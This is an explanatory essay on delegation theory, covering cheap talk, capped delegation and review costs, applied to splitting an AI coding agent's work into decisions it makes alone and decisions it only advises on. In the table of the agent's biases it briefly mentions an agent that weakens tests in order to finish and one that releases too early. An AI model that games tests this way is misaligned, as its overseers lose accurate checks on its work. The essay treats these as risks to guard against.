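# Delegating some decisions to an AI agent while keeping others advisory

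## Deciding, advising and vetoing: the basic models

Delegation means letting someone else make a decision on one's behalf. Economists call the person or organisation whose interests are at stake the principal, and the better-informed party that decides, proposes or advises the agent. The agent's knowledge is the reason to involve it, but its interests or habits usually differ slightly from the principal's, so the principal has to consider how much to delegate. Managers, government departments and juries are agents in this sense. So are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or ordering supplies, with access to real systems.

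A principal can use an agent in three basic ways:

- The agent decides. It picks an action and carries it out alone, within any limits the principal set beforehand.
- The agent advises. It recommends an action, and the principal then does whatever she thinks best.
- The agent proposes and the principal can veto. The action takes effect unless she blocks it, and if she does, a default happens instead (often that nothing changes).

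One AI agent can work in all three ways within a single job. A company might let it restart crashed servers by itself, ask it which hosting supplier to sign with, and have it draft refunds that go out only if a manager approves them. Sorting decisions into these groups is hard mainly when the decisions are linked, for example because they depend on the same facts or draw on the same budget. The theory of a single decision is older and simpler, and most of the theory of several decisions builds on it.

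That theory has two sources. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, trace the study of delegation to Bengt Holmström, who in 1977 analysed a principal who cannot tie the agent's pay to its actions. The principal instead chooses a set of permitted actions and lets the agent pick one. The theory of advice goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which Sobel and Crawford (1982) asked how much a listener can learn from an informed speaker who wants something slightly different.

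### One decision and one biased agent

Both lines of work share a benchmark, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) sets out in full. The state θ stands for the facts that determine the best action, and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The agent observes θ and the principal does not. Someone then takes an action y. The principal wants y to equal θ, and her loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The agent wants y to equal θ + b, and its loss is (y − θ − b)². The bias b is the gap between the action the agent would choose and the one the principal would choose with the same facts.

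Suppose a company has to rent between 0 and 100 servers for next month. The right number depends on demand, and the agent has the forecasts. A bias of 0.1 means that the agent would rent ten servers more than the principal would if she had read the same forecasts. The cause of the bias doesn't affect the arithmetic. A manager who enjoys running a large department would show this bias, and so might an AI agent whose training penalised outages more than waste.

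A principal who ignores the agent does best by choosing the midpoint, 1/2. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. Any arrangement with a larger expected loss is worse than having no agent.

### Why biased advice becomes coarse

Advice in this model is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and binds nobody. If the principal believed the number the agent reported, the agent would report θ + b. A principal who knows b would subtract it, the agent would add more to compensate, and so on, so exact reports cannot last. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium (a pattern of speaking and responding that neither side gains by leaving), the agent in effect tells the principal only which of several intervals the state lies in.

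With b = 0.1, suppose the agent has two messages, "low" for states below some point c and "high" for states above it. The principal picks the middle of the interval she hears, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". If the state is exactly c, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would shift the boundary. So its favourite action, c + b, must lie halfway between the principal's two responses. Solving this gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3. In the server example, the agent can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30", and the company rents 15 or 65.

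The principal's loss is the variance that remains after she hears the message. An interval of width w contributes w³/12, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

At b = 0.1 the agent cannot use three messages. The indifference condition forces each interval to be 4b wider than the one below it, so three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. Once b reaches 1/4, even two intervals do not fit. At b = 0.3 the agent would always say "high", so the principal would learn nothing and her expected loss would return to 0.083.

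The principal does not end up with actions that are too high on average, since she knows the bias and corrects for it. What she loses is detail, and she loses a surprising amount of it to quite small biases. At b = 0.01, an agent that would rent one server too many, the best equilibrium has seven intervals and a loss of about 0.0033, which is like being off by nearly six servers. The agent suffers from this too. As Goltsman and colleagues note, its own loss equals the principal's plus b², so before the state is known both sides would prefer more precise talk, and neither can bring it about. (In other settings the two disagree even about whether to talk. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that with enough disagreement communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party.)

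These figures assume the agent sends a single message, and other procedures do somewhat better. Goltsman and colleagues worked out the lowest loss achievable when a neutral mediator takes the agent's report and gives the principal a non-binding recommendation. In one optimal scheme, the mediator sometimes discards the report and recommends the low action b. This noise weakens the link between what the agent says and what the principal does, so the agent gains less by exaggerating and is willing to reveal more. The resulting loss is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 at b = 0.1 and 0.070 at b = 0.3. Two rounds of ordinary conversation achieve the same loss when b is at most 1/8, and some informative back-and-forth is known to be possible up to a bias of about 0.35. An agent with b = 0.3 can therefore give useful advice through a mediator or in a back-and-forth conversation, but not in a single direct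 message.

### Why handing over the decision often beats listening

If the agent decides, it picks θ + b in every state. This is always b away from the principal's ideal action, so her loss is b². At b = 0.1 her loss is 0.010, about a third of her loss when the agent only advises. At b = 0.01 it is 0.0001, about one thirty-third of her loss under advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found in a general model that a principal prefers delegating a decision to making it herself on the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If she keeps control, she avoids the agent's bias but gets less information, because the agent expects her to act on what it tells her and so reveals less.

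In the benchmark, full delegation beats one round of advice whenever the advice conveys any information. With N intervals, the loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. At N = 2 the second term alone equals b², the loss from full delegation, and that term grows with N. Delegation also beats the principal's own guess until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. At b = 0.3 the loss from delegation is 0.090, and she would do better to ignore the agent.

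In Dessein's phrase, an agent's bias matters "relative to her uncertainty", so its size alone does not determine what the principal should hand over. A bias of ten servers is acceptable when demand could call for anything from 0 to 100, because her blind guess is typically off by 29. If she already knows that the answer lies between 45 and 55, her own guess is typically off by about three, and handing the decision to the same agent would be foolish. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows formally that the loss from free delegation is b² whatever the distribution of the state, while deciding alone gets worse as the state gets riskier.

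Dessein found that keeping a veto right typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme, even though a veto might seem to combine the agent's knowledge with human control.

### Why a cap beats full freedom

If the agent can choose freely, its worst choices are the largest ones. When the right number of servers is 95, it rents 105, which the principal would not want in any state. She can rule out such choices with a delegation set, the set of actions the agent may choose from. Here the best set is a cap on the number of servers.

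Suppose the cap is c. The agent's preferred action, θ + b, is above the cap in all states from c − b up to 1, so the agent chooses c in all of them. If the principal knew only that the state was in that range, she would pick its average, (c − b + 1)/2. The best cap equals this average, because moving it either way would not help her. Solving c = (c − b + 1)/2 gives c = 1 − b.

At b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9 and it binds in the top fifth of states. In the other four fifths, the agent chooses its preferred decision and the principal loses b². In the top fifth, the decision ranges evenly from b too high to b too low for the principal, so her average loss there is b²/3. Her expected loss across all states is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087. At b = 0.3 the cap is 0.7, it binds in 60% of states, and the expected loss is 0.054.

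| Arrangement | Principal's expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides without the agent | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One round of advice, N intervals | 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Advice through the best mediator | b(1 − b)/3 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Full delegation | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegation capped at 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

(A veto has no line of its own because its cost depends on the default.)

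The cap makes little difference when the agent is only mildly biased, because most of the gain comes from delegating the decision at all. Delegating to a badly biased agent is a bad idea without a cap, but with one it is the best option in the table. The cap falls as the bias grows, and at b = 1/2 it leaves the agent no choice, so the principal might as well decide herself.

Melumad and Shibano found the cap for this benchmark of squared errors and evenly spread states, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no rule that uses lotteries over actions can improve on it. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which a single permitted range is best for other distributions and payoffs, and these hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell extended the conditions and used them to explain why members of the World Trade Organization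 agree on maximum tariffs and leave each government free to charge less, as many do.

A single range is not always best, though. Anesi and Seidmann changed the benchmark only by assuming a finite number of possible states, and found that the best delegation set then has holes in it. They give the example of a jury that leans towards reaching some verdict. When the evidence on a serious charge is unclear, the jury may compromise by convicting on a lesser one, so judges instruct juries to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Removing the middle option forces the jury to choose between the more extreme ones. As the number of states grows, the holes shrink and the set approaches the plain cap.

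### What the models assume

In the table, capped delegation does much better than advice, almost entirely because the principal can commit in advance to a rule she may later wish to break. When the agent rents 60 servers, a principal who knows that b is 0.1 can work out that the right number was 50, and she would like to cancel ten. If the agent expects her to cancel them, it will no longer choose 60 in that state, and the two return to the inflated claims that make advice coarse. Anesi and Seidmann point out that optimal delegation is the same game as cheap talk, except that the listener moves first and commits to how she will respond to each message.

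A company can easily write limits into an AI agent's permissions, though they hold only as well as the software enforces them. Committing not to interfere with the agent's decisions is much harder, because whoever granted the permissions can usually revoke them or reverse the agent's actions quickly.

Weaker forms of commitment still help. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2012) studied a principal who can promise only to choose from a certain list, and found that even this improves the advice she gets, though every option on the list is somewhat closer to what the agent prefers than she would like. A principal who will face the same kind of decision again also has a reason to keep her word. In *Relational Delegation*, where a long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents, a threshold much like the cap above is optimal for small biases under almost all distributions.

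The models also rule out payments that depend on what the agent does. Amador and Bagwell give legal and ethical reasons for this among humans, such as rules that stop a regulator from paying the firm it regulates. The assumption fits a company that rents a finished AI model, because the model has no wage to adjust. It fits the model's developer less well, because rewards in training act somewhat like payments, though they come before the model is put to use.

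The model also assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, b. This assumption probably fits AI agents least well, because their bias has to be measured and may differ from one kind of task to the next. However, a cap works fairly well even when she misjudges the bias. If she sets it at 0.9 because she believes b is 0.1, when it is really 0.3, she loses 0.063. That is more than the 0.054 she would lose with the right cap, but much less than the 0.090 she would lose with no cap. If she sets it at 0.7 when b is only 0.1, she loses 0.015, half of what she would lose by only asking for the agent's advice.

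The benchmark unrealistically assumes that the principal has no information of her own and that the agent has all of it without effort. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the principal an unbiased signal of the state and found that it can make the agent's advice less informative, so a well-briefed manager cannot assume she will get the same advice as an uninformed one. Ball and Gao (2023) instead assumed that the agent must exert effort to learn the state. The best delegation set then has a cap and also excludes actions close to the one the agent would choose without learning the state, which gives it a reason to learn. Under some conditions the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. An AI agent that has to read files or run tests to become informed is in a similar position, although which work it would rather avoid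 depends on how its developer trained it.

Finally, the action in these models lies on a scale, but many requests to AI agents are yes-or-no, such as whether to merge a change or send a refund. With only two actions, advice has little room to be coarse. The recommendation either changes what the principal does or it doesn't, and if the principal always follows it, the agent is deciding. A busy manager who accepts every recommendation blurs the line between advising and deciding in the same way, whatever the company's policy calls the arrangement.

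### What changes with several decisions

A cap on a single decision can hold the action below what both the principal and the agent want, as when demand calls for 98 servers and the cap is 90. The principal can't lift the cap, because the agent would also use the extra room when demand was 85. With a second decision, she can allow a more extreme action in one in exchange for a more moderate action in the other. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2026) studies this exchange for two independent decisions of the benchmark kind with the same bias in each. The exchange still helps when the bias is large. At a bias of 2/3, separate caps would leave the agent no discretion, but the principal gains by fixing the sum of the two actions, as a budget does, and letting the agent choose how to split it.

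An agent's bias about one decision can also distort its advice about another. Suppose the same demand forecast determines how many servers to rent and how many support staff to hire, and the agent is biased only about the servers. If staffing were the only decision, the agent would have no reason to mislead the principal. But if she makes both decisions and uses the staffing advice when she rents servers, the agent has a reason to inflate the staffing forecast too. If she instead let the agent rent the servers, up to a cap, that reason would disappear and she could believe its staffing advice.

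## Listing the decisions and finding how they are linked

The company that rented servers and hired support staff faced two decisions that were already separate and named. But most jobs for an AI agent come as one instruction, such as "keep our software running", and the principal has to identify the decisions it involves before she can delegate some and keep others.

A company that runs a booking website uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent repairs failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. It also updates libraries, which are code written by outsiders that the company builds on, and refactors, tidying code without changing what it does. Its access would also let it do three weightier things: run database migrations, which change how stored data is laid out; make production releases, which give customers a new version; and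 choose the cloud supplier that rents the company its servers.

### Splitting the job

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, advises managers to map a job by its consequential actions and to look for places where a recommendation can become an action through a permission, a default or a one-click button. He treats reading records, drafting, sending messages, changing records and committing money as separate delegation decisions. In his billing support example, one screen may let an agent look up an account, draft a reply, send it and waive a fee. An agent that only drafts has no power over customers until somebody adds a button that sends the draft, and people rarely feel they are delegating a decision when they add one.

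By this method, "update the payment library" contains at least four decisions: which version to use, how to change the code on a branch (a separate copy that affects nobody else), whether to merge the branch into the shared code, and when to release the result. Armesto and Kolb (2026) similarly note in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval, and that a company may allow a message as a draft but forbid sending it. People seem to want this kind of separation. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents, often described arrangements in which AI did large parts of an activity while a person kept authority over the important decisions.

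Decisions can be split indefinitely, but each extra one adds work. Six decisions make 15 pairs to test for links, and twelve make 66. A workable rule is to separate two actions only if the principal might want to treat them differently and can enforce the difference. Adding a new library should probably be listed separately because it makes the company depend on another outsider. It would also come up rarely. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents added a new library. But changing a function and changing the lines of code that call it should count as one decision, since either change alone breaks the program.

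### Five kinds of link

Economists call each of the resulting choices a decision dimension. Two of them can be linked in five ways, and each has a test question:

- Payoffs: would the best choice here change if the choice there changed, even for someone who knew all the facts? Two programs that exchange data may work best on similar versions of a library, so how far to update one depends on how far the company updates the other.
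- Information: do the same facts bear on both choices? If the booking page is slow, the cause may be clumsy code or the supplier's slow disks. The measurements that settle this matter both for refactoring and for the choice of supplier.
- Shared resource: does more of one leave less for the other? Migrations and releases may both use up the two hours of downtime that the company allows itself each month.
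- Bias: if the agent had its way on both, would its errors run in the same direction? An agent that updates libraries too early may also rewrite too much code, and both errors mean more change than the company wants.
- Order: does one choice come first, and does it alter the options left for the other? If a migration deletes data that the old version of the website reads, the company can no longer go back to the old version after a bad release.

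In the notation of the benchmark model, two decisions without links have states θ₁ and θ₂ and actions y₁ and y₂, and the principal's loss is (y₁ − θ₁)² + (y₂ − θ₂)². A payoff link adds a term that contains both actions, such as k(y₁ − y₂)², where k sets how much a mismatch adds to the loss. The best y₁ is then (θ₁ + k·y₂)/(1 + k). With k = 1, θ₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.7, the principal should choose 0.6 instead of the 0.5 she would choose without the link. An information link leaves the loss unchanged but makes θ₁ and θ₂ correlated, so learning one changes her estimate of the other. A shared resource imposes a limit such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ B. A bias link means that the biases b₁ and b₂ have the same sign. With an order link, whoever chooses y₂ does so after y₁ is chosen, and may have fewer options.

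Payoff links and information links are easy to confuse, because in both cases a good choice on one decision tends to go with a particular choice on the other. The difference is that a payoff link remains even for someone who knows all the facts. An engineer who knew exactly why the page was slow could often choose the supplier without asking what the agent had refactored, so that link is mainly one of information. But she would still have to match the library versions of two programs even if she knew everything about both, so that link is one of payoff.

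Bias links are easy to overlook because they can connect decisions that share no facts, money or timing. The two decisions in Kleiner's model have nothing in common except the agent's bias, and the principal still gains by limiting them together. Information links matter because they affect how honest the agent's advice will be, and order links matter because they can leave the principal with nothing to decide by the time she hears the advice.

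### The software agent's table

The company can now fill in a table with one row per decision and one column per link. The bias column is based on the assumption that tests have shown the agent tends to finish quickly and change a lot. The other columns describe a fairly ordinary website.

| Decision | Payoffs | Information | Shared resource | Bias | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing tests | Updates, refactoring | Updates | None | Weakens tests in order to finish | Before releases |
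| Updating libraries | Tests, refactoring, migrations | Tests | None | Updates too early | Before releases |
| Refactoring code | Tests, updates, migrations | Cloud supplier | None | Rewrites too much | Before releases and the choice of supplier |
| Database migrations | Updates, refactoring | None | Releases (downtime) | Restructures too early | Before releases |
| Production releases | None | None | Migrations (downtime) | Releases too early | After the four decisions above |
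| Cloud supplier | None | Refactoring | None | Unknown | After refactoring |

Tests, updates and refactoring each affect how useful the others are. A new version of a library may not work with the existing code, so someone has to rewrite that code, and tests are the main way to check the rewrite. *Update from Hell* (2026) studies such cases. The researchers started with 4,660 pull requests that update bots had opened on GitHub and built 203 tasks in which the update also required source code repairs. They chose only updates that needed repairs, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. They also note that existing tests may miss faults that an update introduces.

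When a test fails just after an update, the new version may be faulty or the test may be out of date, and the agent usually knows better than the company which is the case. Decisions about tests and updates are therefore linked by information as well as by payoffs.

Refactoring comes before the choice of supplier in the table because the agent may build the code around a service that only the current supplier offers, which makes switching suppliers more expensive. A company that used a supplier's own database product would have to add a similar link between migrations and the choice of supplier. The agent's bias about suppliers is unknown because the company makes this choice only once in several years and has no record to judge by.

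The table leaves out one shared resource, a person's time, because it depends on how the company divides the work. Each decision that she makes or approves takes some of that time, so if she handled all six, they would all be linked. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, includes the availability of qualified reviewers among the factors that determine what a team can safely delegate.

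### Boundaries the agent can recognise

A line between two decisions is useful only if the agent can tell which side a case is on. The agent can apply the rule "install an update yourself if it changes only the last part of the version number, all tests pass and no file in the payments folder changes" because it can check all three conditions, as can the software that enforces its permissions. "Handle routine updates yourself" is a bad rule because only the engineers know what they consider routine.

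Armesto and Kolb give a rule of this kind for an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, and it must work from seat data less than 15 minutes old. Holmström's billing agent must stop if the payment records don't match, if the customer mentions hardship or fraud, or if the same complaint has come in before. He also wants it to stop when its confidence is low, which is a weaker boundary because it depends on the agent judging itself correctly.

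Some evidence suggests that explicit boundaries help. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave a coding agent 40 maintenance tasks in a real company's system of more than 2,900 files. In one condition the agent received only the request. In the other it also received a list from a second agent, based on stored knowledge of the system, that marked files as editable, for inspection only, required or protected. These labels separate relevance from permission, because the agent may need to read a file that it isn't allowed to change, or change a test that isn't mentioned in the request.

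With the list, the agent made 22 unnecessary edits instead of 56 and missed 34 expected ones instead of 62. Fully acceptable patches rose from 9 of 40 to 18 of 40, so more than half still failed. The list could have helped just by pointing the agent to the right files, so Eun and colleagues also looked at the 21 tasks in which the agent changed at least one of the same files with and without the list. Some of the difference remained. The pilot was small, with one company, one agent and one run per task in each condition.

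Eun and colleagues don't say what the agent should do when the list is wrong, for example when the agent can't finish the task without changing a protected file. The company should decide this in advance, and the safe default is for the agent to stop and report the conflict.

Wording can also change which actions the rules permit. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes when someone rephrases the rules without changing their meaning. A company could do this with little effort by giving its agent the same rules in five wordings and having it sort a list of sample actions into permitted and forbidden under each. If an action is permitted under one wording and forbidden under another, the rule needs to be more concrete.

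### Cases that look alike

A rule the agent can check may still be a poor guide to what the company cares about. By convention, a change in the last part of a version number means that the update only fixes faults. But the library's publisher decides what to call a fix, and some of these updates break things, so the agent may be unable to tell a harmless update from a harmful one.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who hands some cases to a machine that acts without review. The person can see some features of a case and the machine can see others. Cases that look the same to the person form a human category, and cases that look the same to the machine form a machine category. The person hands over a human category if the machine's expected loss on it is lower than hers. The machine has the same objective as the person, so every loss comes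 from what the two cannot see.

In their worked example, four human categories cross four machine categories to make sixteen equally likely cases. The action could be the highest price worth paying for an item, where the person knows how badly she needs it and the machine knows the market. The best action in each case is:

| | Machine category 1 | Machine category 2 | Machine category 3 | Machine category 4 |
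|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human category 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Human category 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Human category 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Human category 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person sees only the row, so she does best by choosing the row's average. Her expected squared error is 272 in rows 1, 2 and 4, and zero in row 3. The machine sees only the column. If its designer wants it to do well over all sixteen cases, it should choose the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its expected squared error is then 70 in rows 1 and 4, 78 in row 2 and 590 in row 3. The person therefore hands rows 1, 2 and 4 to the machine and keeps row 3, and their expected squared error, averaged over all rows, is 54.5.

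The machine now never receives a case from row 3, but the 40s in that row still raise its averages. If the designer leaves row 3 out, the machine's actions become 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the joint loss falls to 5.3. Tested alone on all sixteen cases, the redesigned machine has a loss of 268, against 202 for the original, so a company that compared them this way would pick the wrong one. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap in joint loss between the best standalone machine and the best delegate can be arbitrarily large.

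The principal therefore cannot sort categories one at a time. Adding row 3 to the machine's work would make it worse at the other three, because it can't tell when it is in row 3. She should keep the categories in which she sees enough to act well, and hand over a set in which cases that look the same to the machine need similar actions. The number of possible splits doubles with every extra category, and Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem gets much easier when either the principal or the machine has only a few features that the other lacks. It is also easier when the best action is the sum of a part that depends on what the principal sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees, provided the two vary independently.

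In practice a developer would probably release an agent, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. A flight-booking agent that nobody trusts with business trips would gradually come to specialize in holidays. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always settles, but sometimes on a poor split. In one of their examples, it ends with an agent that handles two categories and does nearly the opposite of what the best agent would do, which handles only a third category. But in their simulations of a simple linear version of the problem, the result came close to the best one as the number of features grew. If the developer instead wants people to use the agent as widely as possible, the resulting agent can be arbitrarily worse for its users.

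Failing tests at the booking company are a good example. One test may be out of date, while another records a refund rule that the company has promised its customers. Both produce the same kind of error message, but an engineer knows which tests record promises. If she keeps the decisions about those tests, the agent can assume that a failure in the remaining ones is more likely to mean an outdated test. Often it is simpler to put the promise tests in a marked folder so that the agent can see the difference too. In the model, what each side can see is fixed, and the person knows from experience who does better in each category, which a company that has just installed an agent doesn't know yet.

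### What the published schemes leave out

Most published schemes for sorting AI tasks rate each task by itself. The fullest list of things to rate is in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026). They name eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality (how much harm a failure would do), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. They would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only for the length of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person has approved it. They also recommend splitting a task until someone can check the result of each part.

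Other schemes use fewer ratings. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to sort 250,000 conversations with AI into ephemeral, operational and high-stakes work. Software development averaged 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 3, but that average combines low-stakes actions, such as renaming a variable, with high-stakes ones, such as deleting a database. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used language models to rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how far an agent could take them. Only 2.4% reached the top level, and few of those were managers' tasks, because the models left the decision with a human.

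Armesto and Kolb come closest to dealing with links between decisions. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions an agent may take alone. An action is inside it if the agent has understood the request, relied on permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and has the authority to act. The more severe the action, the surer the agent must be of all four. At the edge of the envelope the agent asks, and outside it the agent passes the matter up or does nothing. Steps that are allowed individually may be forbidden together, as when the same person drafts and approves a payment, so Armesto and Kolb also set conditions on whole sequences of actions, including their order, their cumulative risk and whether someone can still undo them. Their paper contains no data, and both authors are executives at a company that develops AI agents.

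These sequence conditions cover order, and a limit on cumulative risk can partly serve as a shared resource. Tomašev and colleagues handle order by deciding which parts of a task can run side by side. They also list the resources each task needs, but include no check for whether two tasks draw on the same supply. Eun and colleagues capture one payoff link by marking a test as required for a code change. Holmström warns that neighbouring steps share inputs and look alike, which leads managers to trust an agent with the next step because it did well on the last. He is concerned with competence and doesn't consider whether shared facts give the agent a reason to slant its advice.

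None of these schemes includes a test for information links or bias links between tasks. In the booking company, all of them would probably let the agent refactor on a branch, which is easy to check and undo, and leave the choice of supplier to a person advised by the agent. But if the company also uses the measurements of the slow booking page to decide how many hours of refactoring to allow, the advice about the supplier has the same weakness as the staffing forecast, because an agent that favors rewriting code will blame the code rather than the disks. The bias link causes trouble even without advice, because the agent may go only slightly too far with each update, rewrite and migration, and the company can still end up with a release that contains far more change than it would have accepted.

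## Choosing which decisions the agent makes alone

A company that sorts decisions by stakes alone will keep some it should hand over to an agent. Most advice on dividing work with an agent is to let it act alone on routine decisions and only make recommendations on high-stakes ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose a careful version of this rule. It often gives the right answer, but not because of the size of the stakes. It helps to start by treating each decision as independent of the others.

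### High stakes alone do not favour advice

In the benchmark model, stakes are a number k that multiplies the principal's loss. If k is $1,000, renting 100 servers too many costs her $1,000, while renting ten too many costs $10, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

At a bias of 0.1, she loses 0.010k on average if she lets the agent decide and 0.031k if she decides on its advice. That is $10 against $31 when k is $1,000, and $10,000 against $31,000 when k is $1 million. Every loss in the table scales with k, so the ranking of the arrangements is the same for a trivial decision and a vital one. The advice doesn't improve with the stakes either, because multiplying the agent's losses by a constant doesn't move the point at which it is indifferent between saying "low" and "high".

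The dollar advantage of delegating grows with the stakes, from $21 to $21,000 in this example. A principal who keeps decisions only because they are important therefore keeps the ones where not delegating costs her the most.

This sounds wrong because people usually imagine that a manager with an important decision also reads the contract, phones another customer and thinks it over, rather than only listening. The principal in the benchmark can't do any of that, and the benchmark doesn't account for her time. Adding both to the model better justifies the usual rule.

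### The cost of a person's time

Suppose a person can check the agent's evidence and correct its choice. Her time costs c, whatever the stakes, and some error remains after her review, which costs r per unit of stakes. The agent alone costs k·b², and the agent with review costs c + k·r. Review pays when

k·b² > c + k·r, which is the same as k > c / (b² − r), provided b² is larger than r.

If b = 0.1, r = 0.002 and c = $4, or about five minutes of an engineer's time, the reviewer is typically off by about 4.5 servers where the agent is off by ten. The threshold is k = 4/0.008 = $500, where both arrangements cost $5. At k = $5,000, the agent alone costs $50 and review costs $14. At k = $50, the agent alone costs 50 cents and review costs $4.10. High stakes therefore favour involving a person, because her five minutes cost the same for a small decision as for a large one.

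The difference b² − r deserves more attention than c, the cost of the principal's time. Doubling c only doubles the threshold, but halving the agent's bias raises it sixteenfold, to $8,000. If r is at least as large as b², no stakes are high enough to justify the review. This is the case for a principal who only listens to the agent's recommendation, since her r is 0.031 and b² is 0.010. It is also the case for a manager who approves whatever she sees, because her r equals b² and she still spends c. Keeping high-stakes decisions advisory is therefore good policy only if the person deciding adds something beyond the agent's recommendation.

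The formula works even when the actions don't lie on a scale, because it needs only the average loss per unit of stakes with and without the person. If an agent wrongly pays 2% of refund requests and a reviewer would let through a quarter of those, review saves an average of 1.5 cents per dollar requested, so a $4 review is worth its cost for refunds above about $267.

When the reviewer's hours are limited, c is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time, so she should rank decisions by how much review saves per minute. At the rates above, a two-hour review of a $20,000 decision saves $160. In the same two hours, she could check 24 decisions of $1,000 each and save $192.

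### Facts that only the principal has

The principal may also know something the agent doesn't. Let the right number of servers be θ + h, where only the agent sees θ and only the principal sees h. For example, h might reflect a marketing campaign she hasn't announced. Assume h averages zero, has variance v and is unrelated to θ. If the agent decides alone, her average loss is b² + v. If she keeps the decision, she can take its advice about θ and add h herself. Her loss is then the same as with ordinary advice, and the agent has no new reason to exaggerate.

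In the benchmark, the loss from advice exceeds the loss from free delegation by at most 1/48, or about 0.021, whatever the agent's bias. The gap is exactly 1/48 for every bias between 1/12 and 1/4, and smaller elsewhere. So if v is above 1/48, she should keep the decision, unless the reduction in loss is worth less than her time. In the server example, v is above 1/48 when her private facts typically move the right answer by more than 14 servers. If she would otherwise give the agent the best cap, the threshold is about 20 servers. She doesn't need to know the agent's bias to use this test.

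However, she should first ask whether she could tell the agent about the campaign. Once it is in the agent's instructions, v falls to zero and the case for keeping the decision disappears. The argument still holds for things she can't or won't pass on, such as a confidential merger or a preference she recognises only when she sees the options.

### Growing biases and lasting mistakes

Multiplying the loss by k leaves the ranking unchanged only if the bias stays the same, and there is no general reason to expect that. If an agent's bias were 0.1 on small decisions and 0.3 on large ones, delegation without a cap would be far better than the principal's own guess on the small ones and slightly worse on the large ones. A department head may well overspend more, relative to need, on a new building than on stationery. An AI agent's bias could grow, shrink or stay the same as the stakes rise, depending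 on its training. The principal therefore can't measure the bias on small decisions and assume it is the same on large ones.

Being able to undo a mistake has a more predictable effect. Suppose a decision's effects last twelve months, but the company would notice a bad choice and reverse it after one month. Then the harm is a twelfth as large, with or without review, and the threshold on k rises from $500 to $6,000. A decision can also be bigger than it looks because its effects repeat. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month and priced some items below cost. Setting a price is routine, but the price applies to every sale until somebody corrects it, so k should cover all of those sales.

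For a few decisions, the average loss is the wrong measure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company with $300,000 in the bank could not survive losing $1 million. It should not let the agent make such decisions alone, even when delegation comes out ahead in the formula.

### Three rows of the software agent's table

The booking company can now work through part of its table, using invented figures and an assumed bias of 0.1. For tests and migrations, a person reviews the agent's work, with r = 0.002. For the cloud supplier, she hears advice and then chooses herself, and the facts only she has give v = 0.05.

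| Decision | Stakes (k) | Cost of her time | Agent alone | Person involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing tests | $100 | $4 | $1 | $4.20 |
| Database migrations | $20,000 | $100 | $200 | $140 |
| Cloud supplier | $500,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 | $17,400 |

The agent should fix ordinary tests on its own, but not tests that record promises to customers. If a wrong change to one of those could cost $5,000 in refunds, the potential loss is well above the $500 threshold.

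Migrations take longer to review, so their threshold is $12,500, and a migration with $20,000 at stake is only moderately above it. A backup that the company has practised restoring might cut the stakes to $5,000. Letting the agent act alone would then cost $50, compared with $110 for review, so the company could let it run the migration without review. Spending money to make a risky step reversible can sometimes settle how much oversight it needs.

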